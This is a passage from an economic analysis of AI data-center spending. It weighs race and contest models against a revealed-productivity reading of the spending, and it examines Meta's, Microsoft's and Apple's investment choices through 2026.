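The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published two weeks before the working paper, uses a related contest model to examine how rising spending affects the whole sector. It considers total capital spending of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion over 2025 to 2030, and calculates the sector's surplus by subtracting this spending and debt payments from revenue. In one scenario, AI delivers its full revenue. In the other, productivity is half as high and some of the financing arrangements fail. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and it can turn negative in the second scenario, much as it does in the simple contest when the prize turns out to be $500 billion.

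This surplus is close to what earlier sections called the joint return, because it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond what they pay. If it turned negative, AI firms and their investors would have lost money as a group, but society as a whole might still have gained. The working paper's comparison with the socially efficient level is the stronger claim and needs more assumptions.

### What older theories add

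Economists were studying races long before the AI boom, and their models differ in what the winner gets and what an outsider would see.

In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the first firm to make an invention takes the whole prize. Each firm commits money at the start, and more money brings success sooner on average. Each firm ignores that its success would make its rivals' work worthless, so together they spend more than is best for society. As more rivals join, each firm spends less, but the invention tends to arrive earlier. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980) that competing firms can together spend too much on research yet achieve too little, because they duplicate one another's work.

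Patent-race models fit the research behind leading AI systems better than they fit data centers. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but a company with the second-best AI system still owns data centers that it can rent out.

A second group of models concerns timing. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) considers two firms that can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Suppose that being first is worth $30 billion more than being second, and that each year a firm builds too early adds $10 billion to its cost. If one firm plans to build at the ideal time, the other gains by building just before it, which gives the first a reason to build earlier still. This stops only when they are building three years too early and the extra cost equals the whole advantage of being first. The TIMING test checks for this kind of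 waste.

The BIS annual report describes another reason to hurry, which is that electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce. Firms may sign long contracts to secure future capacity. A rival's order leaves less for everyone else, so a firm could race for these supplies even if it expected the market for AI services to have room for all.

Firms may also build in order to keep others out. Michael Spence's *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) describes an established firm that keeps spare capacity so that a newcomer will expect a price war. Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) pointed out that the threat is credible only if the money is already spent, and that the firm may then use all the capacity it has built. The cloud companies' current shortage of capacity therefore does not rule out this motive. But chips that will be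 obsolete in a few years deter a newcomer less than land and power connections that last for decades. If any of the four largest spenders hoped to discourage the other three, it has failed so far.

An established firm may also have more at stake than a newcomer. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) made this argument about patents in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Suppose a monopoly earns $100 billion, and it and a rival would each earn $35 billion if the rival entered. The monopoly will pay up to $65 billion to keep the rival out, while the rival will pay at most $35 billion to get in. Alphabet may be in a similar position in search.

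### The race is an assumption

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates his model by choosing its numerical settings to match company accounts and published deals. This is a reasonable way to estimate how large an effect would be if the model were right, but it is a poor test of whether firms are racing.

In the simple contest, if four firms spend $730 billion, the formula implies a prize of about $973 billion. If they had spent $73 billion, a prize of about $97 billion would have fitted just as well. Almost any budget is consistent with a contest for a suitably chosen prize, so total spending is not enough to show a race. Evidence of a race would have to be something that a model without a contest fails to explain. Wachter and Wachter read the same boom as a forecast of high returns.

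Rungcharoenkitkul writes, in a passage that PYMNTS quotes, that the potential demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion. He worries about excess "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". The annual report says only that the race "may be partly driven" by a perception that a few firms will dominate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, dropped this qualification and wrote that the perception drives every major hyperscaler to make the same bet. The 1.5 figure is best read as an estimate of how much firms would overbuild if they were in this kind of contest.

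Economists at the BIS also emphasize different causes of overinvestment. Two weeks after the working paper, Aldasoro and colleagues traced the risk to expectations about AI that may be too optimistic. Better forecasts would fix that problem, but not the overspending caused by a contest, in which even perfectly informed firms spend too much.

Other models of an AI race also start from assumptions about the payoff. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri treat the development of artificial general intelligence as an innovation contest in which the winner may take everything. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, assumes that revenue rises exponentially with a model's skill, so that each extra point of skill is worth more than the last. If skill also rises with the logarithm of investment, revenue is proportional to $I^c$, where $I$ is investment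 and $c$ measures how strongly revenue responds to skill. If $c$ is below 1, more investment eventually stops being worthwhile. If $c$ is above 1, doubling the investment more than doubles the revenue, and a firm that finds it profitable to invest on a large scale will borrow as much as it can.

Kuhle compares this to Google, which had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026. He describes firms as going to the limits of their means in an arms race. But the calculation that leads to unlimited borrowing doesn't include rivals. A firm with no competitors would also borrow without limit if its returns rose that steeply, so a firm's stretched finances don't show that it is racing. Kuhle covers rivalry in a separate part of his model, where some of the income comes from outdoing others and so adds nothing to the total.

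### Will a few firms take most of the market?

People often state the premise as fact. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) called the race to build the best AI a winner-take-all game with strong network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. This effect is less obvious for a chatbot than for a telephone system or a social network, because a chatbot works about as well for its first user as for its billionth, though a company may learn from its users' behavior.

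A better argument is based on costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost over all of them. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that such economies of scale could concentrate the market in the future, though they also describe fierce competition among the leading developers. A feedback loop in research would be even more powerful. If an AI system helps to build its successor, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. The BIS annual report includes AI that improves itself among its scenarios for long-run growth, but its contest analysis doesn't depend on that scenario.

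The number of winners may matter less than the phrase "winner take most" suggests. If four firms divided a $1 trillion market in proportion to their spending, instead of one of them winning it all, they would spend exactly as much as in the raffle, because their expected revenue would be the same. How much market share a firm loses when it is outspent matters more. In the raffle, a firm that spends half as much as its only rival has a one-third chance of winning. If its chance were instead 41%, because money mattered less and ideas more, four firms competing for $1 trillion would spend about $94 billion each, half as much as before. (In this case, each firm's chance is proportional to the square root of its spending.)

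Evidence that developers with less computing power can keep up weakens the case for a costly race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open-source models, which anyone can download, repeatedly close the gap to the best models within months. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) reports that the price of leading-quality AI collapsed in 2025, and describes Chinese developers who innovated partly because export controls limited their access to advanced chips. If rivals can catch up this quickly, being first is worth less. The oiip paper adds that the pattern holds only for now, since the leading firms are trying to make their models harder to replicate.

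Firms can still be in a race when they are close together, however. AI World cites a 2005 study of British firms by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that innovation peaks when competitors are level and falls when one is clearly ahead. Spending follows the same pattern in the simple contest. Two equal firms competing for $1 trillion spend $500 billion between them. If each dollar one firm spends counts for twice as much as the other's, the total falls to about $444 billion. When several firms are close together at the top, nobody has won yet and firms have the most reason to spend.

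Price cuts are ambiguous for a similar reason. They may reflect cheaper computing or strong competition, both of which make it harder for one firm to collect a large prize. But a firm that expects the market to settle on a few suppliers may also cut prices now to become one of them.

A 2025 competition paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, judged the winner-take-all risk in AI infrastructure to be relatively low. One of its reasons was that many firms were investing on an unprecedented scale. This is a weak reason, because many firms would also invest heavily in a contest for a few dominant positions until some dropped out. The paper's better reason is that chips, data centers, networks and energy have different suppliers and barriers to entry, so a company that dominates one won't necessarily dominate the rest.

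The same point applies to AI models and the data centers that run them. Open-source models make it harder for one developer to dominate, but they also need computing capacity, which a cloud company can rent out whichever model the customer prefers. Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud businesses are both growing fast with rising margins, which looks more like a shortage of capacity that benefits both companies than a market tipping toward one. The winner-take-most premise therefore seems weaker for renting out computing than for developing models, and much of the four companies' capital spending serves the rental business.

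Firms act on the market they expect, so even a mistaken premise can cause a real race. If executives believe only two or three companies will survive, they may overspend in a market that could have supported ten. Pichai's remark about the frontier suggests he fears something like this, while Jassy's forecast of several comparable models suggests he does not.

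## A study that reads the spending as a forecast of returns

Wachter and Wachter start from nearly the opposite assumption to Rungcharoenkitkul's. In their model, firms maximize their own value and the last dollar they invest just breaks even. If firms really behave this way, their spending reveals how productive they expect AI to be, an inference economists call revealed preference. By this reasoning, the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector, defined as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, has risen about 2.7 times.

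### From spending to productivity

The inference rests on an equation for the amount of capital the firms should want:

$$K^* = z\left(\frac{\alpha\,\Omega}{r+\delta}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

- $K^*$ is the stock of data centers, chips and other capital that maximizes the firms' value.
- $z$ is productivity. When it rises, the same capital produces more.
- $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital. Wachter and Wachter set it at one-third, so 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%, and each new data center adds less than the one before.
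- $r$ is the yearly return that investors require, 15%.
- $\delta$ is the share of the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, 25%.
- $\Omega$ allows for the chance of another jump in productivity next year. It equals 1 if there is no such chance, which is roughly what they assume for spending up to 2027.

With these values of $r$ and $\delta$, a dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, and firms keep building until the next dollar would bring in less than that. The equation also makes desired capital proportional to productivity, so if $r$, $\delta$ and $\Omega$ stay the same, a firm that wants twice as much capital must expect twice the productivity.

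The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. Over 2024 to 2027, their investment comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts. Call the productivity multiple $g$. In the first year, the firms replace what wore out and expand their capital from $620 billion to $620g$ billion. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. In billions of dollars,

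$$620\,\bigl[0.25 + (g-1) + 3(0.25g)\bigr] = 2452,$$

which gives $g \approx 2.7$ and a capital stock of about $1.67 trillion. With their old capital, the firms would produce 93% more after such a jump. They reach 2.7 times the old output only after adding the new capital.

Almost half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no firm had issued formal guidance. Without that year, the same method gives a multiple of about 2.0. The 2027 estimate looks reasonable so far, since the four largest spenders have raised their 2026 plans above the figures in the study. The multiple also falls, to 2.2, if AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of the assumed 25%.

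Even if the method is right, it only recovers what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and note that firms also invested heavily in fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, for demand that did not arrive in time. By their figures, the sector's output has to rise from about $870 billion a year before the boom to $2.34 trillion at the end of 2027. In the year to September 2026, the three largest cloud businesses added about $150 billion to their annual sales. The comparison is loose because the five firms also use their capital for advertising, shopping and other businesses, but most of the required increase has not yet appeared in cloud revenue.

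### Growth scenarios to 2030

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

| Further jumps | Probability | Productivity multiple since before the boom | Added to GDP | AI share of the economy | Yearly investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 2.7 | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 7.2 | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
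| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 19.5 | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Because the sector starts at about 3% of the economy, multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP, and multiplying it by 19.5 adds more than 50%. Even 5% is far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which the study cites, that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

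The spending data support only the first row. The other two rows depend on the 50% chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The range of 5% to 58% therefore comes mostly from that choice and is weak evidence of what the firms expect.

The last column shows investment in the moderate scenario settling at $441 billion a year, about 40% below the $755 billion expected for 2026, because the firms have finished expanding and only need to replace old equipment. A sharp fall in spending would therefore not by itself show that a race had ended, since it could happen even if the firms had been right about AI and had never been racing.

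### Why scaling could pay

The Wachters don't explain why AI should become so much more productive. The usual answer is scaling, which means training and running AI models with more and more compute. More compute makes the models better, better models can do more paid work, and the revenue pays for even more compute. Since data centers and power plants take years to build, firms have to order them before the revenue arrives.

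The research group Epoch AI turned this argument into GATE, a model of the whole economy. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) lets AI do an equal further share of human work, up to a limit. Each further share therefore takes much more compute than the last, but the work is worth a great deal. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year.

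Suppose each tenfold increase lets AI do another 2% of that work, worth $1 trillion a year. Going from $10 billion of computing equipment to $100 billion costs $90 billion and pays for itself in about five weeks. The next step costs $900 billion and pays for itself in under a year. The one after that costs $9 trillion and takes nine years to pay for itself, by which time the chips would be obsolete. So spending can be very profitable for a while even with diminishing returns in capability, and cheaper chips or better algorithms extend that period. But these figures hold only if AI companies collect the full value of the work. If they collect a tenth and customers keep the rest, the $900 billion step takes nine years to pay for itself.

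According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, which is 24% of world output and more than 60 times what the five firms spent that year. Potlogea and Ho then changed two assumptions. When they heavily discounted the benefits of research because a company can't keep all of them, the result barely changed. Adding a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks lowered optimal investment to about 15% of world output, which is still more than $15 trillion.

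They can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know that physical work needs costly robots, and they conclude that the world is probably investing too little. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, is more cautious. It calls the immediate jump to about 20% of world output unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

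The model also has no competing companies. A single planner invests for everyone's benefit, so the $25 trillion is an estimate of the socially efficient amount. The contest model's baseline implies an efficient amount of about $490 billion for the four largest spenders in 2026. The two figures cover different years and kinds of investment, but those differences explain little of the fiftyfold gap. Because estimates of the efficient amount vary so much, comparing actual spending with it is a poor way to detect a race.

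### When uncertainty favors building early

In the earlier example of a $100 million data center, waiting was worthwhile because the information arrived on its own after a year. In GATE, the planner has to train larger models to learn how much work AI can do, so it gains no information by waiting.

A single company that has little to lose by coming second can instead let a rival build the larger model and watch what happens.

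Long building times also favor starting early, at least on the slow parts. Suppose a grid connection costs $10 million and takes three years, and has an even chance of being worth either $50 million or nothing by then. Ordering it now earns $15 million on average. A firm that waits until demand is certain saves the $10 million if demand never arrives, but gets its connection years late if it does.

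In the Wachters' equation, uncertainty always raises spending because the only uncertain event is a rise in productivity. With a 50% chance of another productivity jump, the capital that firms want rises from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion before anyone knows whether the jump will come. If productivity were instead equally likely to rise or fall by half, desired capital would fall by about 4% under the same equation, because extra productivity is worth less to a firm that hasn't yet built the capital to use it.

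Epoch AI expects uncertainty to slow the build-out because investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will invest in stages, selling products and checking the returns before they commit more. Each tenfold increase in compute also lengthens the time between starting a project and selling its results. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

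### The case that scaling must fail

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues for four reasons that the returns will never come. AI revenue won't catch up with costs. Firms will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. Suppliers can't build data centers and power plants fast enough. And more compute has stopped producing much better models.

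He published this in December 2025, and his last reason has held up worst because scaling had not hit a wall. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and better algorithms contributed to the gains along with larger data centers, so this progress doesn't show that the next data center will earn back its cost.

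Storm was partly right about construction. He expected the time needed to build a very large data center to grow from about two years to seven or more, and reported that some gas turbines ordered in 2025 would not arrive until 2030. Late deliveries forced Microsoft to lower its 2026 plan. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Some of those chips may be waiting for buildings or electricity, but the sales suggest that the build-out has not stalled.

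He was also right that companies would need outside money, as Alphabet's sales of notes and shares show. Their ability to repay it depends on revenue, which is the most important part of his case and the hardest to test. He cites estimates that over seven quarters OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion running its models on Microsoft's cloud and took in at least $6.8 billion. Another estimate he cites is that OpenAI would need $983 billion of revenue in 2030 to support its building plans, compared with about $13 billion in 2025.

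Some of Storm's arithmetic makes the outlook seem worse than it is. He says that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay, but he gives this as about 4 million people when it is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year. He also argues that the cost of running AI is soaring because a typical business query now uses 22,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), up from fewer than 220. But he reports that the price of a million tokens fell from $20 to $0.40. By those figures, the cost of a query only doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents, and the answer may well have become more than twice as useful.

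Revenue in 2026 is evidence against the strong form of his claim. Microsoft's AI business had reached $37 billion a year by March, up 123%, and cloud profit margins have risen. But cloud sales don't show whether the AI developers who buy much of the cloud capacity can earn enough from their own customers.

AI developers may earn little profit even if the technology works. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Fortune (2026), compares them to airlines, which provide a valuable service but earn thin margins because they compete hard and depend on expensive equipment from others. This is a more serious problem for the Wachters' method than a technical limit would be. If competition drives down the price of AI, most of the productivity gain goes to customers, and the firms need a gain much larger than 2.7 to break even.

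Storm attributes the spending to irrational exuberance and the fear of missing out. Storm's earlier paper, *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), adds that the United States bet on AI because it could not risk losing a race with China. Disappointing returns alone would not show which of these motives drove the spending.

### What each model takes for granted

Wachter and Wachter say that the current build-out has the character of a winner-take-all race, in which their inference from total investment would overstate the productivity gain. To check how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor and had no rivals to react to. The resulting multiples range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

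This check still attributes all of a firm's added capital to higher productivity, but Oracle might be building to win customers from Amazon. In the study's equation, a dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year. If 9.5 of those cents were revenue taken from rivals, productivity would only have to supply the other 30.5, and the firms would want 1.5 times as much capital. A fall in investors' required return from 15% to 5.5% would increase total spending by the same amount without any rivalry.

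The spending also could not have proved either model wrong. If the five firms had invested twice as much, the Wachters' method would have given a productivity multiple of about 4.9 rather than shown that the spending was wasteful. In *The AI investment race*, a larger prize can likewise always explain a larger budget.

Combining the two models shows roughly how much the choice between their assumptions matters. If rivalry has made the firms' capital 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, as in the contest model's baseline, then without rivalry the $1.67 trillion would be $1.11 trillion, and the implied productivity multiple would fall from 2.7 to 1.8. The addition to GDP in the moderate scenario would fall from about 5% to 2.5%.

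This calculation uses the version of the Wachters' model in which firms can adjust their capital immediately and at no extra cost. It assumes that rivalry changed nothing else in the equation and that the firms were not yet racing in 2022. If rivalry had already inflated their capital by the same factor in 2022, the factor would cancel out and the multiple would stay at 2.7. The calculation also applies the ratio of 1.5 to the whole capital stock relative to a world without rivalry, although Rungcharoenkitkul estimated it for investment relative to the socially efficient level. If the ratio applies only to the money spent from 2024 to 2027, the multiple is 1.9. With the contest model's higher ratio of three, the multiple would be 0.9, implying that AI has become less productive since 2022. That is plainly false, so at least one of these assumptions must fail at the higher ratio.

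## Meta, Microsoft and Apple

Comparing firms that had access to the same technology but made different choices may be more informative than total spending, which is equally consistent with a race and a common opportunity. By the companies' own accounts, Microsoft put about 39% of its revenue into capital assets in 2025, Meta about 36% and Apple about 3%. All three could have afforded more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would rather waste a fortune than be late. Microsoft slowed some of its building early in the year and then sped up again, and Apple eventually licensed a rival's AI model.

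### Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion

Zuckerberg's remark comes from a September 2025 video interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*. Asked about an AI bubble, he said one was "quite possible". According to Heath's write-up, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg reasoned that in past building booms, companies took on too much debt, demand faltered for a couple of years and many of them failed, although what they had built usually proved very valuable. He thought this could happen with AI too, unless the models and the demand for them kept growing every year.

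He added that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because a company that did so would be "out of position" if superintelligence arrived early.

Meta's capital budgets for 2025 and 2026 total about $200 billion. Meta also pledged to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, but that figure is not comparable with capital spending because it includes the company's other American business operations and new hires (Fortune, 2025).

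Whether Zuckerberg's remark makes sense depends on how much Meta would lose by being late. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion unless superintelligence also arrives early, and that the chance of an early arrival is one in five. The expected waste is $160 billion, so building early is worthwhile only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion, or about two-fifths of its market value at the time. A delay alone probably wouldn't cost that much. Meta earns about $60 billion a year, so even if superintelligence doubled its profit, getting it two years late would cost $120 billion. Zuckerberg's reasoning therefore depends on a much larger loss, which could come from a race in which Meta's users moved to a rival's products and stayed there, or from missing out on superintelligence that multiplied profits many times over.

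Other parts of the interview point to a race. He said he had started a new AI lab because Meta was not on course to be at the frontier, and that he wanted the lab to have "significantly higher compute per researcher than any other lab". If another lab doubles its compute per researcher, Meta may have to double its own to stay ahead, even if its researchers have no good use for the extra chips. The target may be partly a recruiting pitch, though, and it is easier to reach with a small team.

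Zuckerberg also observed that a bust is a great opportunity to buy other companies' assets. A rich company that believed this and feared no rival could build slowly and wait for a bust to buy them. The chips would be out of date by then, but the buildings and grid connections would still be useful. His decision not to wait is some evidence of racing under the TIMING test, although he considered a bust possible but not certain.

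A founder who likes large projects might have said the same things. Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls about three-fifths of the votes through a class of shares with ten votes each. He would bear about $25 billion of a $200 billion loss, and the other shareholders, who can sell their shares but can't outvote him, would bear the rest. He has also spent heavily before with much less competition. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $70 billion from 2020 to 2025, and Meta was well ahead of its competitors in that market for most of that time.

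### How Meta could earn it back

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can rent out their data centers, but Meta has no established cloud business and must recover most of the cost through its own products. If Meta spends $140 billion, wants a 10% return and keeps its servers for five and a half years, it needs roughly $33 billion a year on top of running costs, by the method used earlier for the four largest spenders. That is 16% of its 2025 revenue, nearly all of which came from advertising.

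AI that chooses better posts and advertisements could plausibly bring in that much, and outsiders would see only higher advertising sales. Zuckerberg told Heath that an AI agent had improved parts of the Facebook algorithm, though he said such changes were still a low percentage of all improvements. One year's increase would pay for only one year's spending, so if Meta spends as much in 2027, it will need another $33 billion.

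Muse, Meta's AI, is still expensive to run. According to remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and then profitable once its revenue has grown. If so, equipment that serves one million users today could serve ten million in a year, and a company in no hurry would delay some purchases. Meta may need the equipment for training, or may expect use to grow more than tenfold. It might also be buying now because users who settle on another company's assistant may stay with it.

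In January, Meta set its 2026 budget at $115 billion to $135 billion, and it has since raised the bottom of that range to $135 billion. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* attributes the growth in spending to Meta's new lab and its core business. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, including $35 billion in the third quarter. To reach $135 billion, it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter.

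The budget leaves out most of the cost of the Louisiana and Texas data centers that Meta partly owns and will lease. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025, it said the first lease would last only four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed part of the buildings' value for their first 16 years. For example, if Meta had guaranteed $20 billion and the buildings were worth $15 billion when it left, it would owe the investors $5 billion. The short lease lets Meta leave if demand disappoints. A company determined to win at any price would hardly need that option, but the guarantee makes using it expensive.

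Meta is probably the clearest case of racing among the four largest spenders, since Zuckerberg described success as being ahead of other labs. His voting control lets him act on that view when other shareholders object. It also makes it hard to judge how much rivalry has increased Meta's spending, because a founder with his record might have spent much of the money even without rivals.

### Microsoft slows down and runs short

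In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft built what the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the two largest data centers on Earth. It also rented capacity worth billions of dollars from Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Much of the expansion was for OpenAI, which at the time got all its computing from Microsoft.

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled data-center leases. The Decoder reported that the company was still developing land but had stopped or delayed construction of some buildings, as well as orders for cooling and electrical equipment. Microsoft said it might pace its building in some areas but would keep growing in all regions. It also kept its plan to spend $80 billion in the fiscal year ending that June, according to Fortune (2025).

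Outsiders disagreed about the reason for the cancellations. TD Cowen thought OpenAI was moving its business to other suppliers, including Oracle, and that total demand for rented data centers would hardly change. In another note, which TipRanks summarized, the bank linked the cancellations to late deliveries of power and equipment, and said Microsoft was looking for more space near its existing sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Hits Pause, CoreWeave Retreats* suggested that Microsoft might have lowered its demand forecast.

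The commentator Siegler thought that Microsoft had set a limit on its spending. OpenAI had just announced Stargate, a plan for giant data centers, and he estimated that Microsoft would have had to spend about $180 billion a year, instead of $80 billion, to accommodate it. Microsoft let others pay for it. If Siegler is right, Microsoft gave up part of its largest customer's business to a competitor because the price was too high, which a company racing for market share at any cost would not have done.

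By October 2025, Microsoft was short of capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft had spent $34.9 billion in the quarter, almost $5 billion more than it had forecast. It planned to expand its AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year and nearly double its data-center footprint in two years. Only months before, it had expected spending growth to moderate, The Standard reported in *Microsofts massive AI spending draws investor concerns shares slump*.

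In a new agreement that month, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, CIO Dive reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, still said he would turn away business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. But Microsoft's orders became more concentrated over the following year, when OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion that Microsoft added to its order backlog, according to the investor Tunguz.

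Microsoft doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the slowdown. Azure grew 40% in the third quarter of 2025, 43% in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third. It would probably have grown faster with more capacity, and its rivals' shortages made it harder for customers to leave. Still, Azure's growth is some evidence that a cloud company can pause without losing its place, and executives who believe that have less reason to race.

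### What the slowdown can test

The RESPONSE test requires a rival that cuts its budget for reasons its competitors don't share. Microsoft in early 2025 looks like a good candidate, because losing OpenAI's exclusive business was a problem for Microsoft but not for Google or Meta. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent over 60% more in 2025 than in 2024. On a simple reading, they were not trying to match Microsoft, since they would then have slowed down too.

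Microsoft cut some of the growth it had planned for later, but its capital spending still rose by more than half in 2025. It also reaffirmed its $80 billion budget, which gave rivals little reason to slow down.

OpenAI's move to other suppliers also complicates the test. Suppose OpenAI moves a $10 billion order from Microsoft to Oracle. Microsoft's spending would fall by $10 billion and Oracle's would rise by the same amount, although neither company had reacted to the other's budget.

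Rivals might also have taken the canceled leases as a sign that demand was weakening, in which case they could have slowed down even if they weren't racing. In a contest like the raffle described earlier, firms may spend more when a rival drops back, so even a real cut by Microsoft could have led rivals to spend either more or less. Other news arrived at nearly the same time, including Stargate and a cheap, capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

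Microsoft's return to rapid spending is also hard to interpret. Its waiting customers are enough to explain the decision, and Hood's word "behind" most likely meant behind demand. But Microsoft could also have been following Alphabet and Meta, which warned of higher spending in the same week.

### The budget cuts of 2026

Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, but neither cut meant it was pulling back from its computing build-out.

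The July change came from accounting. Microsoft decided to spread the cost of its data centers and offices over a longer period, and Hood explained that fewer of its future leases would therefore count as capital spending, CFO Dive reported. Accountants usually treat a lease as a purchase if it covers more than 75% of a building's life. If Microsoft leases a building for 15 years and expects it to last 18, the lease covers 83% of the building's life and counts as a purchase. If Microsoft expects the same building to last 25 years, the lease covers only 60% and counts as ordinary rent.

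Microsoft's October cut came from late deliveries. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that the company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, although it had forecast more than $50 billion. The shortfall is about as large as the $5 billion cut for the year. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* adds that some contracts with outside suppliers of AI computing had slipped into the first half of 2027. Microsoft still wants the capacity and will record the spending when the capacity arrives.

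Microsoft could cut its spending quickly, because about two-thirds of it goes on processors and Hood has said the company can slow those purchases if demand changes. But she forecast spending of more than $50 billion for the last quarter of 2026. She also expected spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027, partly because of more processors and higher memory prices, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*.

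Microsoft is more careful with cash than Amazon or Alphabet. In *The Risks of Microsoft's Relatively Restrained Capex*, Ramaswamy reports that its free cash flow was $19.6 billion in the quarter to June, when both rivals burned cash. Leasing helps by spreading payments over many years, but it also leaves Microsoft waiting for other companies to finish their work. In November, EconoTimes relayed reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. The review would be evidence of restraint if Microsoft canceled contracts because it no longer wanted the capacity, but not if it replaced slow suppliers with faster ones.

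### Apple buys a model instead

Apple spent about $12.7 billion on capital assets in its fiscal year 2025, roughly a tenth as much as Amazon. This was about 3% of Apple's revenue, the same share as in 2022, while Meta's share rose from 27% to 36% over the same period. The change is more informative than the level because Meta already ran its social networks from its own data centers before the boom. The companies' public pledges don't reflect their difference in spending. In August 2025, Apple promised to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years, the same sum as Meta, but Apple's total included purchases from suppliers.

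In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's AI models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. Under the assumptions used for the largest spenders, $1 billion a year would cover the cost of about $4 billion of data centers, excluding power and staff. Apple could not have built its own leading model for close to that amount.

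Apple's restraint is weak evidence about the cloud companies because it doesn't rent out computing capacity on their scale. Meta is a closer match to Apple, since it too serves billions of consumers and has no large cloud business. Meta could also have licensed a model. But Google competes with Meta for advertising, and Meta knows that depending on another company's platform can hurt its sales. After Apple changed the privacy settings on iPhones in 2021, Meta expected to lose about $10 billion of sales in 2022. If Meta builds its own AI to avoid depending on one that a rival has paid for, it is racing by the definition used here, because the rival's spending threatens its position.

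Apple can also keep its spending low only because other companies spend heavily. If Google had not developed Gemini, Apple would have had one fewer model to license and might have had to build more itself. Its low budget is therefore partly a response to its rivals' high budgets, so using it to estimate what Meta or Microsoft would spend if rivals didn't matter would exaggerate how much of their spending is racing.

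Stock returns in 2025 are weak evidence of whether Apple was right to hold back on spending. Apple's shares rose about 9% that year, less than Microsoft's 15% or Meta's 13%, but more than the 5% at Amazon, which spent the most. Alphabet's rose about 65%. Investors were also reacting to tariffs, phone sales and court rulings.

### Statistical studies and share prices

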